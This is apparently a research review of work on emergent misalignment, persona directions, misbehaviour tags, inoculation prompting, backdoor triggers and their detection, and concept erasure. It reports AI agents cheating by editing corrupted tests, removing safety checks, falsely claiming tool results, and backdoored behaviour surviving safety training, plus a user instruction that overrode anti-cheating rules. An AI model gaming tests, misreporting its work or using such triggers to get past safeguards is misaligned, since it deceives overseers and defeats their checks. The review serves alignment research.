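Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned each copy of the model on about 6,000 examples of either insecure code or incorrect advice in one field, such as health, law or car maintenance. They then asked 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

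To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activity. The researchers selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had become most active after fine-tuning, then steered GPT-4o with each by adding its direction at every token. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment.

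The strongest feature, named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary web text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers. Subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, at strengths that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code also worked, reducing the share of misaligned answers from the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%.

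Many of the ten features stay active over long passages and often peak on innocuous words. They seem to represent what kind of person is speaking. They are useful against misbehaviour made of ordinary words because they don't depend on a telltale token. A misbehaviour tag might activate such a feature too, but a decoder that subtracts predictions would use only the feature's effect on the next token.

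In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a similar structure in one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answer twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful, so any difference in the model's activity while it processed the answer came from the description of the speaker.

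Nadaf repeated this in four fields, including code and sport, and extracted a group of four directions, called a subspace, from each. On a scale where 1 means identical, the subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. Most of what they shared lay outside the directions for writing style, so the model was not just recognising a tone of voice. Nadaf then removed the shared subspace from the model's activity or added to it, with these results:

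- **Removal throughout harmful fine-tuning** cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.
- **Addition to the original model** raised misaligned answers from zero to 45.4% at the strongest setting within the planned range.
- **Removal during generation**, from a model that had already learned to misbehave, eliminated about 36% of the misalignment, with a margin of error from 17% to 52%.

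The last result is the closest to what a decoder does, and it is much weaker than the first. Either the fine-tuned model can express its misalignment in other ways, or removal during generation is a weaker intervention. The intervention during training succeeded completely, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Nadaf could not tell whether it had removed misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character at all, an ability that negative guidance needs.

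Other work suggests that the timing and form of the intervention matter. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in *Persona Vectors* that single directions could strengthen or weaken misaligned traits. Nadaf notes that when the researchers penalised such a direction during training, the model came to represent the trait along other directions. Similarly, *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that constraining a fixed set of features during fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but that the misalignment returned when training continued for longer.

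Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning, in a 2026 study that Nadaf also describes. Misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%, perhaps because the training compensated for the push. Steering only at generation time avoids this problem, provided the developer never trains the model with the steering on.

Together, these experiments make it plausible that a model can represent a general misaligned mode and that a developer can steer it away from that mode. However, Nadaf's model had already been trained as an assistant, so its "pre-existing" subspace may have come from that training rather than from pretraining, where a developer would normally introduce a tag.

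### Steering an agent away from gamed tests

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, as the payroll agent does when it edits a test. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent it in Qwen3.5-27B, an open model working as a coding agent for up to 120 turns per task. They used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests are deliberately corrupted so that an agent can pass them only by cheating.

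Another language model had labelled the sentences in earlier transcripts where the agent chose to cheat or explicitly declined to. From the average activity in 24 transcripts, the researchers computed a direction pointing from declining to cheating. They used it in two ways. The first pushed every token of the agent's reasoning away from cheating by a fixed amount. The second, called capping, changed a token's activity $h$ only if it went too far along the cheating direction $v$:

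$$h' = h - \max(0,\; v\cdot h-\tau)\,v$$

If the threshold τ is 2, capping lowers a token's score along the direction from 5 to 2 but leaves a score of 1 unchanged. Capping therefore adapts to the situation, much as the adaptive guidance methods do.

The researchers also trained a direction by optimisation, adjusting it until it made 108 cheating sentences less likely and sentences such as "I should not hack the tests" more likely. The table gives percentages for selected settings over 60 runs. An honest submission is a solution that follows the task's description without cheating, even though it fails the corrupted tests. The last column gives the share of the original, uncorrupted tasks that the agent solved.

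| Method | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Written rules against cheating | 2 | 78 | 77 |
| Capping, from labelled sentences | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Fixed push, from labelled sentences | 0 | 78 | 77 |
| Fixed push, optimised direction | 0 | 92 | 82 |

Steering nearly eliminated the cheating, and the differences in the last column are within the margin of error. But a prompt with written rules did almost as well. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile. When they added a user instruction to pass the tests and ignore any conflicting rules, most of the benefit of the written rules disappeared. The steered agent is likely more resistant, but this is unproven because they do not report the same attack on it.

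The direction mixed honesty with finishing the task. The agent tended to decline to cheat just before it handed in its work, so steering it away from cheating also steered it towards finishing. This may explain some of the extra honest submissions.

The researchers noticed that activity along the direction was especially volatile shortly before the agent cheated, which suggests that it spikes briefly instead of rising steadily. If so, the cheating may depend on a few decisions, and intervening only at those points could prevent it without disturbing the rest of the agent's work.

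The direction also had some effect outside programming. On 309 written tasks that reward cheating, steering away from cheating by a fixed amount cut the cheating rate from 42% to 28%. The researchers had tuned that amount on other examples. They also had the model write short stories in which the main character would lose something by telling the truth. Steering towards cheating made the characters lie more often, and steering away from it reduced lying by a smaller amount.

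### Would a tag learned from text recognise the model's own misbehaviour?

Meek and colleagues took their labelled examples from the same model they later steered. A tag trained into a model before it can act as an agent would have to be learned from examples of people lying and descriptions of AI misbehaviour. Documents about misaligned AI did make the base models in *Alignment Pretraining* choose misaligned actions more often, but those models were choosing answers about what an AI should do, which is very different from secretly editing a test file.

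Wang and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, that had learned to cheat on programming tests. Both scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions that had exposed emergent misalignment. Yet both more often claimed to have answers that required tools they lacked, and more often removed safety checks that blocked a goal.

The toxic persona feature was more active than normal in the cheating GPT-4o, so it might serve as a warning. It gave only incomplete control, since adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o increased the removal of safety checks but not the false claims about tools. Adding a separate feature, most active in conversations where one person deceives another, did increase those claims. A tag based on comic-book villains could therefore miss a polite, competent, dishonest agent.

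Experiments on deception have a related weakness, because they often tell the model to lie. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids telltale words in its training examples. It cuts the last five words off 306 true statements, so that each could still end truthfully or falsely. Each statement appears in a pair of examples that differ only in whether the system prompt describes the assistant as honest or deceptive. A direction found this way can't depend on the vocabulary of the answer, but it may represent obedience to an instruction to deceive, which would be absent in a model that lies for its own reasons.

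Steering away from deception may also fail to produce the true answer, because suppressing a false answer doesn't necessarily make the true one likely enough to replace it. *Rift* (2026) steers the smallest GPT-2 from a deceptive state towards an honest one. On prompts that had made it answer falsely, the number of correct answers rose from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20, averaged over three runs, and steering too strongly made the output collapse. GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards, so a larger one might recover more correct answers.

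A capable model could also misbehave without treating its action as misbehaviour. Suppose the payroll agent concludes that test 12 must be wrong and edits it. If the model treats the edit as a repair, the deception tag will not make the edit more likely, so subtraction will not suppress it. Researchers could measure how often this happens by training a tag on written accounts of AI cheating, subtracting its prediction on ImpossibleBench, and comparing the result with steering based on the agent's own transcripts.

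## How much risk does a bad mode that can be turned on add?

Anyone who can supply a misbehaviour tag can bring out the behaviour it labels. How much risk this adds depends on which model the developer would have trained instead. In the gearbox example, the false claim "perfect" has a probability of 0.6 under the deception tag. In an untagged model trained on the same messages, a few dishonest sentences in the prompt could raise that probability to 0.50, so the tag adds 0.10. In a model trained only on honest messages, it would stay at about 0.1, so the tag adds about 0.50.

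A developer who will keep the bad text anyway, perhaps because the model would lose too much ability without it, should compare the tagged model with an untagged one. If the developer could do without the text, they should compare the tagged model with one that was never trained on the text.

Someone who holds the model's weights could turn on the labelled mode deliberately. In a hosted product, a leaked tag or a wrong setting could turn it on. An ordinary conversation could also trigger it by resembling the tagged text, even if no one meant harm or made a mistake.

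### Ordinary contexts that resemble the bad text

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested common remedies for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on bad examples mixed with good ones, followed by good ones, or reworded to look acceptable. They then asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a cue from the bad training data.

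In one experiment with generated recipes, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. A GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

Other experiments used insecure code, which has security holes the user had not asked for. Their cue was usually a harmless system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string. In the table, the fish result is for that one question, and the others are averages over all eight questions.

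| Training data | Model | Cue | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | Fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Python string | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Python string | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
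| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Python string | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Python string | near 0% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Teaching request | near 0% | 7.1% |

Standard tests missed the problem because they did not contain the cue. The fish-recipe model also scored normally on TruthfulQA, where openly misaligned models do badly. Averages hid the fact that, on certain questions, misaligned answers with the cue became rarer as the researchers added more insecure code, although the overall rate went up.

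Dubiński and colleagues doubt that someone who doesn't know the bad data could guess the right cues. They point to an Anthropic study in which safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but left up to 70% of it on some tests where the model acted as an agent. A developer who has tagged the bad text has a better chance of guessing the cues, because the tags show which passages to imitate when writing tests.

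None of the mixtures in the table contained a misbehaviour tag, so a model can learn a context-dependent bad mode without one. Dilution did reduce misalignment. In the original study of emergent misalignment, GPT-4o trained on undiluted insecure code gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts evoked coding.

### Naming the bad behaviour during training

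Inoculation prompting works much like a misbehaviour tag. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leaving it out when the model is used. In a simple test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training examples included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model often wrote in capitals without the prompt but kept answering in English.

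They then used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including one of insecure code. Inoculation almost eliminated misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but the models still wrote insecure code without the prompt.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. In the weighted average, the prompt already makes the bad answers likely, so fitting them requires little increase in the weight on misbehaviour in other contexts.

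A meaningless string did not have this effect, and neither did a prompt about code that left out the security flaws. A name could work if the model had already learned what it stood for. After the researchers taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" inoculated it about as well as a plain statement about Spanish. The same method worked less well with a character who writes in capitals. A model would probably need to learn what a new tag means before the tag could protect it in fine-tuning, which is why O'Brien and colleagues first trained their model on documents about the new token.

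The inoculation prompts that most reduce misalignment once they are removed also seem to trigger it most strongly when they are put back. Dubiński and colleagues describe a small 2026 study by Bejjani, who fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice and found a near-perfect correlation between the two effects. A tag used for subtraction would probably have the same trade-off, though Bejjani measured inoculation.

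### How much comes back

Tan and colleagues had already noticed that several system prompts, including one that only mentioned the kind of code the model writes, could still make inoculated models give misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues found that even a request to be truthful could cause such answers. The same request did not cause them in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

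Their most extreme case was a GPT-4.1 model trained on 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The table compares the results with those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose model learned to give risky advice.

| Behaviour measured | Without inoculation | Inoculated, no cue | Inoculated, with cue |
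|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 gives its name as Hitler | 31% | 1% or less in most training runs | nearly 100% |
| The same models give misaligned answers to general questions | 11% | 6% | 13% |
| Risky-advice model gives misaligned answers to similar questions | 49% | 21% | 38–51% |

In the first two rows, the cue is the inoculation prompt itself, and every test also used an unusual answer format taken from the training examples. Without that format, the persona did not appear. In the last row, the cues are ordinary words related to the invented token, such as "sandbox" and "simulation". O'Brien and colleagues did not include the token itself in their prompts, and including it might have raised the rate further. On subjects unlike the training advice, the same words raised misaligned answers from 17% to between 27% and 37%.

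The inoculated models behaved better than models that learned from the same bad examples without inoculation when no cue was present, and worse when one was. Someone who supplies the cue on purpose gains about 69 percentage points on the first measure but only 2 on each of the others. When cues appear by accident, average misbehaviour over all conversations matters more. If the table's figures held generally, inoculation would lower that average unless cues appeared in more than about 30% of conversations on the first measure, 71% on the second and 93% on the third. The inoculated models were worse than a model that never saw the bad examples, even without a cue.

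These figures are a rough guide at best, because the results varied greatly between training runs. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought out the Hitler persona 90% of the time in some models and never in others. Telling a model *never* to adopt unexpected characters could also bring it out. With a different inoculation prompt, only wording very similar to that prompt brought out the persona.

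*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* offers a partial explanation for such odd cues. In this 2026 study of Qwen2.5 models, a prompt tended to revive a suppressed behaviour when it put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording or meaning. The study covered two behaviours and does not establish cause, but it suggests that a filter for the tag and words like it would miss some contexts that can revive the behaviour.

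The source of the bad examples also mattered. In the experiment closest to deception, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the false answers, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned once the prompt was restored. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, 11.6% were misaligned, and prompts with similar or opposite wording had no effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on false answers alone, but 3.1% of the time when the examples included reasoning about why a false answer was wanted.

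Tagged web text resembles the versions of these experiments that had worse results, because other people wrote it and it rarely comes with an explanation. But pretraining would give a model far more examples of tagged and untagged text to tell apart, which might make the bad mode less likely to appear without the tag. Korbak and colleagues' test with hostile prompts does not settle the question, because they gave their tagged model the good token, not the bad one.

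Later methods are designed to leave fewer unintended triggers. For example, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with an added component, and *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) varies the prompts during training.

### A leaked tag or a wrong setting

With a hosted model, the provider's software controls whether the tag reaches the model. If it reliably strips the tag from users' messages, leaking the tag's name does little harm by itself.

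Mistakes inside the company are harder to rule out. An update could drop the ban on the tag, or an engineer could copy a configuration meant for safety tests into the product. A guidance setting with the wrong sign could also strengthen the labelled mode instead of suppressing it. An untagged model has no such setting, so this risk counts against the tag under either comparison.

How long such a mistake lasts would depend on the behaviour. If the model insulted customers, they would notice within minutes. A model that subtly distorted the truth in its reports might run for weeks, because each report would look normal. The provider can reduce the risk by checking the model's answers to a fixed set of questions after every change, as long as the labelled mode would visibly change some of those answers.

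### Someone who holds the weights

If a developer publishes the weights, it can't filter the tag out of users' prompts. The tag is also likely to turn the bad mode on. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, trained four open chat models to change their behaviour when a special token appeared in the system prompt. The behaviours were benign, such as refusing harmful requests, writing in a set style or naming the model's maker.

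On average, the behaviour appeared in 97% of tests with the token and in fewer than 2% without it. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, 10 to 20 examples with the token were enough. Gemma 2 9B was less reliable, with 82% on its weakest task. Triggers of a few tokens worked about as well as much longer ones. Most triggers still worked after further training on ordinary instructions, though training on code weakened some.

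These behaviours were simple, requiring only a stock phrase or a refusal, and a convincing lie about a particular test log is harder to produce. The 2% figure also comes from ordinary prompts, so, like the standard tests of misalignment, it could miss what happens in contexts that resemble the trigger. But harmful behaviour can be just as durable. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which triggered misbehaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training.

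A reliable switch adds the most risk to a model that is otherwise hard to misuse. In Si and colleagues' comparison, the more effective of two attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 71% of the time, so a switch that always worked would have added at most 29 percentage points. The better attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded 39.5% of the time, so the switch could have added about 60 points. The tag therefore becomes more useful for getting around a model's other safeguards as developers improve them.

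Someone with the weights can also retrain the model, and even retraining on harmless data can undo refusals, as training on mathematics problems did in Maini and colleagues' tests. If the model has read the bad text, using the tag instead of retraining may save them only a modest amount of work. It would save more compared with retraining a model that never read the text, because that retraining would also have to supply the missing knowledge.

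Keeping the tag secret is unlikely to help for long. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for triggers in fine-tuned models without running them. The models had learned to agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city whenever a certain phrase appeared. Khilar compared their weights with those of the original model and a few harmless fine-tuned versions, and used the comparison to rank every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary cases.

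This is early evidence from one independent researcher, who used a made-up task and models far smaller than current ones. Someone who sets out to hide a trigger can defeat the method. The method also needs a copy of the model from before it learned the trigger, and no such copy exists if the tag was there from the start of pretraining. But a tag with its own special token is hardly a secret, because the vocabulary published with the weights lists it.

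In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. This method did not need the original model. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this scored about 204 standard deviations above harmless ones on their measure, and prompts that nearly matched the trigger scored almost 4 above. An auditor could therefore get a hint of the trigger from these near misses.

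Both methods are meant for people checking a model they don't trust. If the weights are public, anyone can use these methods, so a developer should assume that the tag will become known.

### The argument over a switch to an evil character

One reader of Dearnaley's 2023 proposal to tag deceit, criminality and similar behaviour praised the idea but worried that a bug or leaked weights could create an AI that was as misaligned as possible. Another thought it was risky to give a model a simple switch to an evil version of itself, but wasn't sure how risky.

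Dearnaley partly agreed. He wrote that publishing the weights of a model with a criminality tag would be unwise because criminals could turn the mode on, although a developer might be able to remove it first. But he thought that reproducing a particular misbehaviour on demand could be useful in a carefully isolated system, both to test other safety measures and to study what happens inside the model. The fish-recipe experiment supports this point, because a tester who did not know about the fish would have had no reliable way to bring out the misbehaviour, and a tag provides one.

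He also argued that the underlying ability is hard to avoid, because people want models that can write crime novels or help criminologists, and a model clever enough to do that can simulate a criminal mastermind. He proposed one approach for behaviour that almost nobody should ever turn on and another for behaviour that some settings require. He accepted that a model is harder to keep safe if all its behaviours are easy to switch on or off.

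Later research supports the claim that such modes exist without tags. Nadaf found a shared set of directions for bad characters in a chat model before any harmful fine-tuning, and Dubiński and colleagues produced context-dependent misbehaviour just by mixing data. Leaving out a tag would not have removed the mode in either case.

But this defence holds only when the comparison is with an untagged model that has read the same text, and even then a switch can make misbehaviour more reliable. Suppose a harmful task requires the model to misbehave at each of five steps. If it does so 31% of the time, independently at each step, it completes the task in about 0.3% of attempts. At 97% per step, it completes the task in about 86% of attempts.

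Another of Dearnaley's reasons for optimism was that villains in fiction always make a fatal mistake, so a model that imitates them should be bad at long-term planning. But a criminality tag would also cover text about real crimes, some of which succeeded.

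## Can the benefit be kept without releasing the bad mode?

A developer can benefit from a labelled mode without giving it to everyone who receives the model. The developer can keep the mode in a separate file, train the released model to imitate guided output, teach the model to recognise the behaviour without learning to write it, or remove the behaviour after training.

| Design | Who holds the bad mode | Steering that remains | Main cost |
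|---|---|---|---|
| Separate anti-expert or adapter | The operator | Full, but only where the operator runs the model | A second prediction for every token |
| Training on guided output | The operator, until it deletes the original model | A fixed amount, built into the weights | Extra training and damage to related subjects |
| Classifier instead of a labelled mode | Nobody, unless the model learned the behaviour from other text | Adjustable, but limited to words the model already proposes | Labelled examples of the behaviour |
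| Removal after training | Nobody, if the removal lasts | Little, since the model has less to steer away from | Extra training, which later training can undo |

### A bad mode in a separate file

Liu and colleagues subtracted a toxic anti-expert from GPT-2. Because the anti-expert was a separate model, an operator could have published GPT-2 and kept the anti-expert private. An adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the main weights stay fixed, could do the same job with less memory. The operator would train the adapter on bad examples, attach it to get the prediction to avoid, and detach it to get the ordinary one.

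Putting the bad mode in a separate adapter keeps the full strength of subtraction, but only on the operator's own servers. People who download the main model without the adapter get no steering. If they also get the adapter, they can attach it to bring out the bad mode.

Keeping the adapter separate hides only what the adapter adds, so the design protects less if the main model has already learned the behaviour from ordinary web text. A dishonest prompt can then draw out much of that behaviour without the adapter.

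It also matters which part is removable. In *Receler* (2023), it is the safeguard, a small "eraser" inserted into an image model and trained to imitate negatively guided output while the original weights stay unchanged. Anyone who receives the two parts separately can discard the eraser and recover the original model. Similarly, users of the first public version of Stable Diffusion could easily switch off its safety filter because they had the code and the weights.

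### Training an image model on guided output

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built negative guidance into the weights instead. At each step, an image model predicts the noise to remove from a half-finished picture. The researchers trained a copy of Stable Diffusion towards this target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t,c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t,c) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t)\big]$$

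Here $x_t$ is the half-finished picture, $c$ is the name of the unwanted concept and η is the guidance strength. The bracket is the change the name makes to the original model's prediction, and the target reverses that change.

The copy first draws a half-finished picture of the concept. The frozen original then predicts the noise twice, with and without the concept's name, and the copy is trained to match a target computed from those two predictions. Training repeats this 1,000 times, one picture at a time. It needs no collection of images, because the two models produce all the training data.

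The formula changes what the model does when a user asks for the concept. A text model trained the same way would write "perfect" 4% of the time under the deception tag, instead of 60%. The tag would no longer trigger this behaviour, but the model might still write "perfect" 20% of the time without the tag.

Gandikota and colleagues found a similar difference between two versions of their method. When they trained only the layers that process the prompt, Van Gogh's style disappeared mainly from pictures whose prompts named him. When they trained the other layers, the training also affected pictures whose prompts did not mention the concept, so they used this version to remove nudity. A developer who fine-tunes a tagged language model would likewise have to train both its tagged and untagged predictions on guided output.

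On 4,703 test prompts, the original model produced 796 images with exposed body parts and the retrained one produced 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers had trained from scratch on filtered images using 150,000 GPU-hours, produced 417. Stronger guidance removed more nudity but damaged unrelated images, in which a classifier recognised ordinary objects less often.

| Guidance strength η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
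|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Removing whole kinds of object did more damage. Across ten objects, the classifier's average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased object, but also to 63.2% on the other nine. When churches were erased, the model stopped drawing their crosses but largely kept the buildings. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) adds that erasing "nudity" with this kind of target lowers the quality of pictures of a "woman" or a "person".

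Gandikota and colleagues claimed that users could not bypass the erasure even if they had the weights, so the weights would be safe to distribute. That claim was too strong for this kind of retraining, because Shin and colleagues could find an artificial word that brought back an unlearned concept in about 15 minutes per model.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways erasure might work. It might make the concept itself less likely, or it might only disrupt the internal guidance that normally leads the model to the concept. In the second case, the knowledge could remain and might be reached by another route. They tested models with hostile prompts and probes, and examined the images the models drew in place of the erased concept. They found a tension between keeping side effects small and resisting hostile prompts.

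### The same idea in language models

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, adapted the method to text and called it ELM. It compares the model's predictions under two descriptions of the writer, an expert in a dangerous subject ($c_-$) and a novice ($c_+$). The training target is

$$p_{\text{target}}(w \mid x) \;\propto\; p(w \mid x)\left[\frac{p(w \mid x,c_+)}{p(w \mid x,c_-)}\right]^{\eta}$$

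ELM builds its target with the expert and anti-expert rule, using two prompts in place of two extra models. It then trains an adapter to match that target on dangerous text and the original model on other text. For smaller models, it also trains on guided continuations to keep the writing fluent.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions on biology and cybersecurity as a proxy for knowledge useful to an attacker. Guessing would score 25%. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

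| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 → 33.1 | 61.8 → 27.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 |

Without training on the other text, Zephyr's MMLU score fell to 23.6%, about the level of guessing. After the full training, probes of Zephyr's internal activity found almost none of the erased knowledge, and an attack that optimised a hostile suffix for 5,000 steps failed to recover it. These results are better evidence of erasure than a low test score alone, but the researchers still warn of a "false sense of security" because a model could retain knowledge that their measures miss.

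ELM removes knowledge of a subject rather than a way of behaving. A model that no longer knows how to make a virus more dangerous cannot explain it under any prompt. But deception relies on general knowledge of what is true and what people will believe, which a developer wants the model to keep.

### Unlearning the disclosure of personal data

*Classifier-free guidance in LLMs Safety* (Smirnov, 2024) dealt with behaviour more directly. The task came from a competition and started with a version of Llama 3 8B that had learned to repeat personal data. The model had to stop doing so even when the data appeared earlier in the conversation.

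Smirnov used other prompts and models to write alternative answers, and kept those in which a name-recognition program found no personal data. He then trained adapters on pairs of answers to prefer the one without personal data. In a second version, he added opposed instructions to the training examples, and swapped the preferred and rejected answers when the instruction said to share personal data. This gave the decoder a clear contrast for classifier-free guidance, but it also trained the adapter to share personal data when instructed to.

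The table shows how many personal details the program found in answers to 50 test conversations. Ranges cover training runs of two and three passes through the data.

| Training | Guidance during generation (γ) | Personal details | Score on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 246 | 42.9% |
| Preference training | None | 4–11 | 44.3–45.7% |
| With opposed instructions | None | 12 | 45.7% |
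| With opposed instructions | 2 | 3–5 | 44.3–47.1% |
| With opposed instructions | 3 | 1 | 45.7% |

Ordinary preference training achieved nearly all of the reduction, using one prediction per token and no switch. Guidance removed most of the few remaining details, but counts of 4 or 12 are too small to rank the methods reliably. On a larger set of 150 conversations, guidance with a revised formula left 19 details, and ordinary preference training left 27. The general scores change in steps of about 1.4 points, which suggests the test had only about 70 questions, so it could have missed a modest loss of ability.

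At γ = 3, the ordinary formula also produced clumsy text, such as "you don't have personal name". Smirnov traced this to the boost that subtraction gives to rare tokens, the problem that the plausibility cut-off addresses. His revised formula subtracts probabilities instead of their logarithms:

$$\hat p(w) = p(w \mid c_{\text{neg}}) + \gamma\,\big[p(w \mid c_{\text{pos}}) - p(w \mid c_{\text{neg}})\big]$$

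If the positive prediction is the ordinary one and the negative prediction is the tagged one, this is equivalent to excluding the tagged text exactly, provided γ is $1/(1-p(b \mid x))$. A γ of 3 would then be right only where the text has a two-thirds chance of being the tagged kind. The new formula removed the clumsy wording from Smirnov's example, but a fixed γ can still overcorrect elsewhere.

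Smirnov also tried subtracting weights instead of predictions. He took half of the change that training on personal data had made to the weights and subtracted it from the original Llama model. The resulting model still disclosed 175 details and scored 0% on the general questions.

He suggests that an operator could attach or detach the adapters to control access to personal data. As in *Receler*, the adapter is the safeguard, so the sensitive file is the model without the adapter.

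### A new model with the tag left out

Dearnaley suggested that a developer might distil a model that had a criminality tag, by training another model to imitate its behaviour with the tag permanently off. He thought the new model might be safe to publish, although it would be bad at writing crime fiction.

The developer could generate text from the tagged model with negative guidance and train a new model on that text, or on the guided probabilities. At α = 1, the new model would learn to write "perfect" 4% of the time, and would need only one prediction per token. The developer could also check the generated text and discard failures before training, which is difficult to do while a user is waiting for an answer. The new model would learn any mistakes that passed the check, so the plausibility cut-off would matter here too.

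The risk depends heavily on whether the new model starts as a copy of the tagged model or from fresh weights. Fine-tuning a copy takes little compute, but the copy may keep the bad mode in hidden form, as Shin and colleagues' image models did. A model trained from fresh weights has no old mode and no tag in its vocabulary, but it could still learn about misbehaviour from the guided text. Training it would also take about as much compute as training any new model on that much text. Either version would be hard to steer further, because the developer has deliberately weakened the bad prediction that subtraction needs.

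### Recognising the behaviour without writing it

A classifier can learn what bad text looks like without learning to continue it. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, built one into a chatbot. The last part of a language model, called a head, normally turns its internal activity into a score for each possible next token. DIRECTOR adds another head, which estimates for every token how likely the text is to be acceptable if that token comes next. The decoder multiplies the two results:

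$$\hat p(w \mid x) \;\propto\; p(w \mid x)\; p(\text{acceptable} \mid x,w)^{\gamma}$$

GeDi uses the same arithmetic, so an accurate classifier would again lower "perfect" to 10% at γ = 1 in the gearbox example. But GeDi needs a second language model that can write in both modes, while DIRECTOR gets its estimate from one pass through the main model.

The researchers tested a 400-million-parameter chatbot on toxic prompts, to which it tended to give toxic replies. They also used conversations that people had labelled to try to stop it contradicting itself. They used separate classifiers to evaluate the replies.

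| Method | Safe replies | Replies without contradiction | Seconds per safety reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 60.7% | 77.0% | 0.23 |
| Choosing the best of several finished replies | 74.6% | 87.0% | 0.25 |
| FUDGE, a separate classifier applied at each token | 62.8% | 88.0% | 1.99 |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 92.1% | 0.32 |
| DIRECTOR with extra training of the classifier head | 93.3% | 94.2% | 0.29 |

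Each example labels only the token that came next, so the extra training pushed the classifier's scores for all other tokens towards 50%. In ordinary conversation, word overlap with human replies stayed almost the same for every version.

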